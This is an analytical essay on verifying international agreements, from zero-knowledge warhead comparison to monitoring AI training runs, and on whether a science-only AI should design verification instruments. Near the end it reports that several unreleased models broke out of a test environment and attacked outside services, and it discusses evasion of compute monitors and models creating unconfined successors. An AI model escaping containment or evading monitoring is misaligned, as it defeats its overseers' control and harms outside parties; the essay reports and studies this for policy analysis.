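Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed another solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues applied the idea to a physical measurement comparing a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

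Inspectors send neutrons through the object towards an array of detectors on the other side. Some parts of a warhead block more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host country secretly loads each detector with some counts in advance. If a genuine warhead adds t counts at a particular detector, and every detector should finish at the same total N, the host loads N − t. After the measurement the detector shows

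(N − t) + t = N

The inspectors see the same total everywhere, apart from random variation, and so get a blank picture.

Suppose N is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 300 counts at one detector, so the host loads 700. If a fake lets more neutrons through and adds 400, the total is 1,100. Random variation is about the square root of 1,000, or 32 counts, so an excess of 100 stands out. The variation doesn't reveal the secret 300 either, because the loaded counts also vary randomly and the spread depends only on the total.

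The host might try to load the detectors to suit a fake. It must therefore prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object in question. A set that hides the fake would give the wrong result on the real warhead, so the host has at best an even chance of passing off a fake in each round, and less than one chance in a thousand of doing so in ten rounds out of ten.

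The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), by Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, describes a working version that they built and used to compare arrangements of metal cubes. Neutrons leave visible bubbles in its detectors, so neither side had to trust the other's electronics.

The method shows that two objects match, but not that the reference object is a real warhead. Inspectors could choose the reference from a missile on duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defence. The instrument reduces the exposure of secrets, but inspectors would still need to visit a missile base to do this.

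In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy had combined a zero-knowledge method with a neural network. They trained the network on simulated objects, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with substitutes. A plastic barrier full of holes scrambles the neutrons before they reach the detectors. This should hide the object's shape but still let the network recognize the material.

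Glaser's method compares each object with a reference, whereas the Chinese network relies on what it learned in training. Inspectors would therefore have to trust the training data and the finished program, and a neural network is much harder to check than an array of bubbles. No treaty uses either method, but the Chinese research matters politically because it suggests that at least some Chinese weapons scientists take the problem seriously.

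### What an agreement on AI would measure

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. A training run is the process in which chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was building but would not limit what either could build, so it would require less of both countries than a cap would.

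The size of a run is the number of calculations it uses:

number of chips × calculations per second × share of capacity used × time

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations if they ran at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days. The European Union's AI law sets its threshold for the most closely regulated models at 10²⁵.

Large training runs need a lot of power, cooling, and thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track the chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one run over many sites.

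Monitors would have to check that operators had described each declared use of the chips accurately, and that nobody was using other chips in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. To check declared work, a monitor could repeat randomly chosen parts of the calculation on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the declared parts were false and every false part failed the comparison, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

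Monitors could also compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. In the example, if they confirmed how the operator used 90 per cent of the computing, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations would remain unexplained, too few for a run above the European threshold. But three such data centres would together leave just over 10²⁵ unexplained, enough for such a run. The monitors might have to confirm a larger share at each site, or show that the sites could not have worked together.

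Counting calculations does not directly measure what a model can do. Better training methods may let a developer reach the same ability with a smaller training run, and Daley points out that some models gain abilities by doing more calculation after training, when they answer questions. The threshold would need regular revision, and each revision could reopen the negotiations.

Nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. Researchers are learning to interpret how neural networks work internally, but their results would not yet convince every expert, let alone a rival government. Until that changes, an agreement can more reliably limit how developers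 make a model than what the model does.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals, interviewed 18 experts, and identified six largely separate ways to check whether rules on AI are being followed. These methods cover only large projects, which use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Both sides have to trust the chips' suppliers, and some existing chips may need replacing |
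| Devices on network cables | Devices that both sides have inspected read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much computing took place, and monitors repeat some of the declared work | Monitors need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
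| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several layers can make up for one another's gaps. If each of six layers had only a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and all worked independently, at least one would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work all depend on employees who are willing to talk. If those three layers succeeded or failed together, the figure would fall to 76 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the value of having six depends a good deal on whether they are.

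The three layers that rely on people could start soon, because they need little new technology. The other three were mostly unbuilt or untested when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Engineers still had to develop or identify suitable network devices and sensors, and design cases that would reveal tampering with the equipment inside. Nobody had worked out how to confirm from network data that a group of chips had done only the declared work. Monitors also needed tests for programs and data designed to mislead them.

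Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every problem they found, but they expected that a determined government could get around the technical layers until research had progressed much further. Their position is therefore closer to that of seismologists in 1958 than in 1996, because they have a reasonable plan but very little experience of whether it works.

### Inspectors in place of missing instruments

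Scher and Thiergart similarly judged in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They were still fairly optimistic, because inspectors could do much of the verification in the meantime.

Future chips might confirm their location by answering coded messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This would reveal only a chip's rough location, and it requires chips that can keep a secret code safe from a government's engineers. Inspectors could instead start at once by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that nobody removes them.

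Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users, which are small amounts of text, but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. Engineers could set this limit with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing the programs. The limit would be less effective if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

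Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check whether the chip is doing its declared work. The hardware would sit in a case that disables the chip if someone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

The argument for inspectors makes the large assumption that governments strongly want an agreement. Earlier rivals often refused inspectors even when they had some interest in a deal. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about military projects or a company's most valuable methods. Instruments that need less access could matter most when governments want an agreement only moderately, since governments that want one badly enough may accept inspectors anyway.

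### When better analysis reveals more

Daley's warning about the trade-off between transparency and security applies especially to data centres, because one building may hold commercial, scientific and military work. Monitors might ask how many chips it contains, how the operator connects them and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a country could concentrate its computing on one project and where its bottlenecks were.

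Even brief reports can reveal sensitive information when combined. Repeated statements that a laboratory has stayed below a threshold might show how often it runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store the data and analyze it years later with much better AI. A government deciding what to disclose would have to guess what future programs might find in the data.

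Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability, which means that the design itself should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Glaser's warhead method comes close, because the measurement never produces the secret picture. An AI data centre is harder to monitor this way, because it does many kinds of work and sends out many kinds of signal. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody knows whether this would work across a whole agreement when the monitored state is hostile.

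Even a perfect filter would cover only the data that passes through it. Rival intelligence agencies would keep collecting from other sources, and a report that seems harmless by itself might give them the information they lacked.

Monitoring must also be fast. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery is still important, but it comes too late to prevent the run. A monitoring system would have to report during training, and the parties would have to agree beforehand how to respond. More frequent reports also reveal more about the work, which makes faster monitoring harder to reconcile with secrecy.

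### From proposals to talks

Governments have discussed AI risks but have moved slowly towards checking one another. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and it is hard to see what an outsider could measure to confirm it.

In August 2026 Daley still described the monitoring of AI training as something that might happen in the future. He suggested starting with national or unofficial exercises, in which laboratories, chip makers and security experts would test what each system could detect and what information it would leak. Baker and colleagues had also called for pilot projects, either as voluntary commitments by companies or with government AI safety institutes, and for independent teams to try to defeat the designs.

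Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits on military AI, since governments are still deciding what they want from it. They point to confidence-building measures, such as openness about military research, as a possible first step. Even if the monitoring instruments existed, a treaty would be harder to write because companies rather than governments lead AI development, and because the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

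It is also unclear whether the leading countries want restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Daley adds that a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the race has little reason to warn its rival.

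If that changes, governments may want instruments quickly. The scientists who prepared the test-ban network had about twenty years to test their methods before diplomats finished the treaty. Daley doubts that anyone working on AI will have that long, and recommends short rounds of joint testing that engineers can revise as the technology changes.

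## Whether science-only AI should concentrate on verification tools

Most of the tools for checking an agreement on AI do not exist yet. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reported in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the problem, even by an optimistic count. A science-only AI could add a great deal of labour to such a small field. But it could also work on vaccines or cheap energy, so concentrating on verification tools is justified only if they would do more good.

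### Who has argued for something similar

Nobody seems to have published exactly this argument. Hubinger, who proposed the science-only AI, did not mention verification, but did describe a weakness that makes verification work more attractive. A system that knows nothing about people cannot help researchers align other AIs, which means making them act as people intend. Hubinger warned in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the system's discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer, and suggested steering the system towards work that could help with alignment, such as copying a whole brain in software. Verification tools are a less exotic option that might let rival governments agree to develop AI more slowly, though the tools would not align it.

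Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a collection of services that do limited tasks, such as engineering design, under human supervision. In a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler predicted that AI would let states quickly design and deploy verification systems alongside defensive weapons, and urged states to prepare plans before they want to use them. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* includes mutual verification in an alternative to racing. Unlike science-only AI, though, Drexler's services may know a great deal about people, and some would help with negotiation.

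In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a Scientist AI that would speed up research, block dangerous actions by other AIs, and help scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence. They did not include treaty verification among its uses, although they thought that preventing misuse would take international treaties as well as technology.

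Forethought, a research organization, makes the closest argument in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). It applies differential technological development, the idea of deliberately building protective technologies sooner than dangerous ones. The paper lists nine kinds of AI application that people should speed up, including treaty verification and enforcement. But its examples of that kind include AI arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. IFP describes a similar inspector, which would read a rival's files, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. A science-only AI could not do that job, because the files would be full of information about people.

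*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated verification project at a US national laboratory. Verification is the right task, but the paper does not reserve it for a science-only AI.

### The case for the role

Much of verification is physics. Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI could consider several theories at once and choose the experiment that would most reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a tremor is equally likely to be an explosion or an earthquake. One measurement gives a high reading for 90 per cent of explosions and 10 per cent of earthquakes, and another for 60 per cent of explosions and 40 per cent of earthquakes. The first supplies about 0.53 bits of information and the second about 0.03, so the first is roughly eighteen times as informative. An AI can calculate this without knowing who might have set off a bomb, or why.

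Engineers can also test the results against events whose causes they already know, as the developers of NET-VISA did with a week of seismic records. But such tests can mislead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe a program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A seismic program could fail similarly if all the explosions in its training data came from one test site, because it might learn to recognize the site. The test events therefore have to come from places that were not in the training data.

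Rival governments can each build a copy of an instrument and try to fool it. They also still decide what to limit and what counts as a breach, since the AI only supplies a design.

The field is also short of money and labour. Forethought expects companies to develop profitable AI applications soon after they become possible, but thinks deliberate effort could bring some neglected applications forward by many months or even years. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* lists confidential monitoring among the applications that commercial incentives will probably not support well enough. A government or charity could start this work without waiting for a rival to agree.

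### If governments do not want an agreement

Krass wrote in the *Conclusion* of SIPRI's 1985 book that engineering or money could solve some verification problems, but that the most complex ones were political and psychological. In *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) likewise thought that treating arms control as mainly technical neglected politics. Drexler concedes in *Coercive Cooperation* that political and institutional barriers would remain after states had recognized a shared interest.

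Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, noticed that nuclear-armed governments were willing to commission studies of verification but resisted asking officials to examine the underlying political disputes. They speculated that modern states are more comfortable with technical issues. If they are right, producing many AI-designed sensors might even do some harm, by giving governments something to show instead of negotiating.

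The usual reply is that political openings are short and hard to predict, so the tools should be ready beforehand. The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested its seismic network long before diplomats finished the test-ban treaty. But the INF Treaty worked even though the two leaders signed it before engineers had finished the neutron detector. Building tools early probably speeds up agreements more often than it rescues ones that would otherwise have failed.

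The experts' long preparation also had the two sides working together for years, which an AI could not do by itself. Perkovich and Acton thought that joint work by national laboratories could build confidence between governments. If an AI produced a finished design in an afternoon, the two sides would have the instrument without having worked together on it.

There are some signs of a political opening on AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to IFP. However, the request came from employees rather than governments, and nuclear diplomacy is in poor shape. Verification systems need negotiators' skills as well as engineers', and the Vienna research centre VCDNP warned in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that the present standstill may leave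 negotiators less capable when nuclear talks resume.

### Designing against a cheater

Verification instruments have to work against people trying to defeat them. Having no model of people handicaps a science-only AI less than one might expect, because it could look for ways to cheat by studying the physics. Latter discovered decoupling this way, by asking what a cavity does to a shock wave. For each design it considers, an AI could search for the physical arrangement that best hides a violation and judge the design by how well it performs in that worst case.

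Suppose sensor A detects 95 per cent of ordinary violations but only 10 per cent of those muffled in a cavity, while sensor B detects 60 per cent of both. Sensor B is better, because a cheater facing sensor A would dig a cavity. This assumes only that the cheater picks the best method available.

It may be impossible to catch every method of cheating that physics permits. A government with unlimited money and miners who never talked could hide a good deal. Deciding which methods are realistic requires knowledge of budgets, bureaucracies and how secrets get out. Some cheating hardly involves physics at all. Iran, for example, delayed inspectors and renovated a workshop before they could take samples.

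Searching for evasion methods may also bring back some of the danger that a science-only AI should avoid. Hubinger noted that modelling an agent, such as a human, makes a system more likely to become an agent itself. A program that keeps searching for the best way to cheat is modelling a kind of agent, though a very simple one.

People could look for ways to cheat instead. IFP proposes a contest in which teams each receive a small cluster of AI chips and make mock agreements with one another. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected, or for proving that another team had broken one. A science-only AI could then work on any equipment faults the contest exposed, but it couldn't help if a team had won by persuading an inspector to overlook a violation.

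### Trusting a rival's invention

A government has good reason to be suspicious of equipment that its rival's AI designed. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an online post from August 2026, notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a computer chip that both trusted. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the concentration of trace elements in it, without altering the circuit that an inspector sees. The government would also have to accept without proof that the AI was science-only.

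The post describes a draft design by Naci Cankaya that needs no shared chip. Each side uses only its own electronics, and the two sets of machines exchange nothing but light. A glass splitter sends a copy of everything leaving a data centre to a computer owned by the inspecting country. That computer sends home only fingerprints, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data but do not reveal its contents. The inspectors later choose some outputs at random, and both sides' computers repeat the calculations that produced them inside a sealed room.

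If n random checks find no violation, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the work breaks the rules. After 300 clean checks, that limit is about 1 per cent, however large the data centre is. The design suits models that are answering users. Training would be harder to check, because many machines have to exchange results constantly and the calculations run for a long time.

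A rival doesn't have to trust whoever thought of such an arrangement, human or AI, because its own engineers can examine a glass splitter. They could also ask their own AI to look for flaws. Drexler points out that AI advisers don't have to be impartial, since systems with different biases can check one another. A computer-checked proof might also help, but it could only show that the design was sound, and somebody would still have to confirm that the actual device matched it.

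The need for trust rules out some of the AI's cleverest work. If its most sensitive detector is too complicated for the other side to understand, a cruder one may be more useful.

### Targets and surveillance

Better sensors also help armies and secret police. The satellites that counted Soviet silos also located targets for American missiles. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small groups gain and keep power at everyone else's expense.

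Engineers can reduce this danger by building instruments that measure very little, such as Glaser's system for comparing warheads. A science-only AI would not know why measuring little mattered, so the people who set its task would have to ask for such an instrument. An army paying for the work might well ask for one that measures more.

Other uses of science-only AI carry this danger too. Bengio and colleagues say their own system might help people design bioweapons and explosive devices. A science-only AI that concentrated on medicine would also need safeguards, probably stricter ones.

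### Comparing tools with vaccines

Vaccines and cheap energy help people whether or not rivals sign an agreement. Forethought considers a similar example, AI that boosts crop production. If hunger makes war more likely and war makes catastrophe more likely, better crops would indirectly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Forethought guesses that tools aimed directly at major risks deserve higher priority, but it considers only threats to humanity's survival in its ranking. Someone who gives more weight to ordinary hunger and disease could reasonably disagree.

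A simple formula makes the comparison easier:

expected value of a tool = P × Q × V

- P is the chance that a political opening comes while the tool is still useful.
- Q is the chance that the tool then decides the outcome, so that there is an agreement with it and none without it.
- V is the value of the agreement.

In an invented example where P is 0.2, Q is 0.05 and V is 1,000, the tool is worth 10. If the same AI has a 30 per cent chance of finding a vaccine that people would use, and the vaccine is worth 40, the vaccine project is worth 12, slightly more than the tool.

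Doubling any factor doubles the tool's value, so the factor with the widest range of plausible values matters most. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Tool's value at the low end | Tool's value at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 20 |
| Q | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 50 |
| V | 500 | 2,000 | 5 | 20 |

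Q matters most in this example. The ranges are guesses, but history gives some reason for making Q's range so wide. A better instrument would have changed almost nothing when the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, whereas air samples were nearly decisive against CFC-11. Q also depends on which instruments the parties already have. In 1963, for example, a better radiation sensor would have had a Q near zero because the existing ones were good enough.

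P and Q also depend on each other. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to make up for many missing tools if governments want an agreement badly enough, so a new tool matters less in a strong opening than in a hesitant one. Suppose P consists of a 0.05 chance of a strong opening, with a Q of 0.01, and a 0.15 chance of a hesitant one, with a Q of 0.1. The tool's value is then

(0.05 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.1) × 1,000 = 15.5

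Nearly all of this comes from the hesitant opening, and the tool is now worth more than the vaccine. Because the ranking changes so easily, it is a poor reason to give up either project.

People who expect uncontrolled AI to cause a catastrophe would say the example sets V far too low. If an agreement on AI is worth 100,000, a tool with a Q of only 0.005 is worth 100, far more than the vaccine. They may be right, but multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous value can justify almost any project, so the argument needs independent evidence that the tool would matter.

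The value of an AI finding a vaccine also depends on when someone else would have found it. If a drug company would have found it two years later, the AI's contribution is only the benefit of having it two years earlier. Fewer people work on verification, so an AI would probably bring an advance there forward by more time.

The formula is more useful for choosing among verification tools than for choosing between verification and medicine. By the formula, building instruments where no adequate one exists, as with stored warheads and AI training, is a better use of effort than slightly improving good seismometers. But it gives little reason to concentrate on verification alone, because the first few missing instruments would probably be much more valuable than the twentieth, and an AI that can run many copies of itself can work on vaccines at the same time.

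### When technical work becomes cheap

Leading AI models can already do some technical work better than people. According to IFP, Anthropic found that its models clearly outperformed people at speeding up the training of an AI model when both had the same limited time. IFP also cites research in which models designed working viral genomes.

Testing a verification instrument is more like showing that a genome works, which takes a laboratory, than like measuring whether training has become faster, which a computer can do. After laboratory testing, rival governments still have to accept the instrument.

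Suppose a new instrument takes ten years: two for design, three for testing and five for winning acceptance. If AI speeds up design a hundredfold, design takes about a week, but the whole process still takes eight years. Speeding up design a thousandfold instead would save less than another week.

More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and they expect adoption to take decades because organizations change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, and AI has since become much more capable than their examples suggest, but their argument still fits diplomacy well. The test-ban organization took 16 years to adopt NET-VISA as its analysts' starting point, and Forethought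 expects coordination tools to spread more slowly in diplomacy than in business.

Faster design could shorten the later stages too. If a foreign laboratory objected that a detector revealed too much, an AI might offer ten alternatives the next morning. AI could also simulate thousands of attempts to cheat before anyone built the equipment. But it could not provide more data from real nuclear explosions for calibration, or speed up parliamentary votes.

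Adoption will therefore probably become a bigger obstacle than developing the tools. That weakens the case for having science-only AI concentrate on verification, since it would speed up development, which was already becoming easier. A general model could also draft treaty language, explain an instrument to legislators and look for terms both sides might accept.

### Whether a science-only AI is still an option

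The leading models of 2026 are general and have learned from human writing of all kinds. A developer who wanted a science-only system would have to train it separately and exclude material about people from its data. That is harder than it sounds, because scientists write about people too. For example, an archive of papers on seismic monitoring contains decades of argument about whether Moscow was cheating.

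Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that smaller models are beating larger ones in molecular biology. One protein model that outperformed the previous leading method has only 111 million parameters, very few for a modern AI model. A small, specialized system like this could plausibly separate seismic signals or arrange neutron detectors. It would be much less likely to come up with a new kind of treaty instrument, because that takes knowledge from several fields.

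Bengio and colleagues suggest a compromise: using a powerful general system to train narrow ones that know only the relevant science. Their own system, however, will not be science-only. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's organization LawZero, describes training it on human writing while teaching it to separate what people claim from what is true. Drexler goes further and argues that an AI can have a narrow task without narrow knowledge. A general model that designs only sensors would fit that description, but it would lose the protection Hubinger hoped to get from an AI's ignorance of people.

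That protection has become more attractive since July 2026, when, according to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services. This would have been much harder for a system that had never learned about networks, passwords or people. The protection would still be incomplete because, as Hubinger pointed out, a model confined to science might create other models that are not confined to it.

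A strictly science-only AI is therefore still a realistic option for designing parts of an instrument, such as the program that sorts signals or the shape of a detector. Small parts are also the easiest for a rival to test. Developers will probably use general models for the whole job of turning a diplomat's complaint into a working device, and will have to make those models safe in some way other than limiting them to science.
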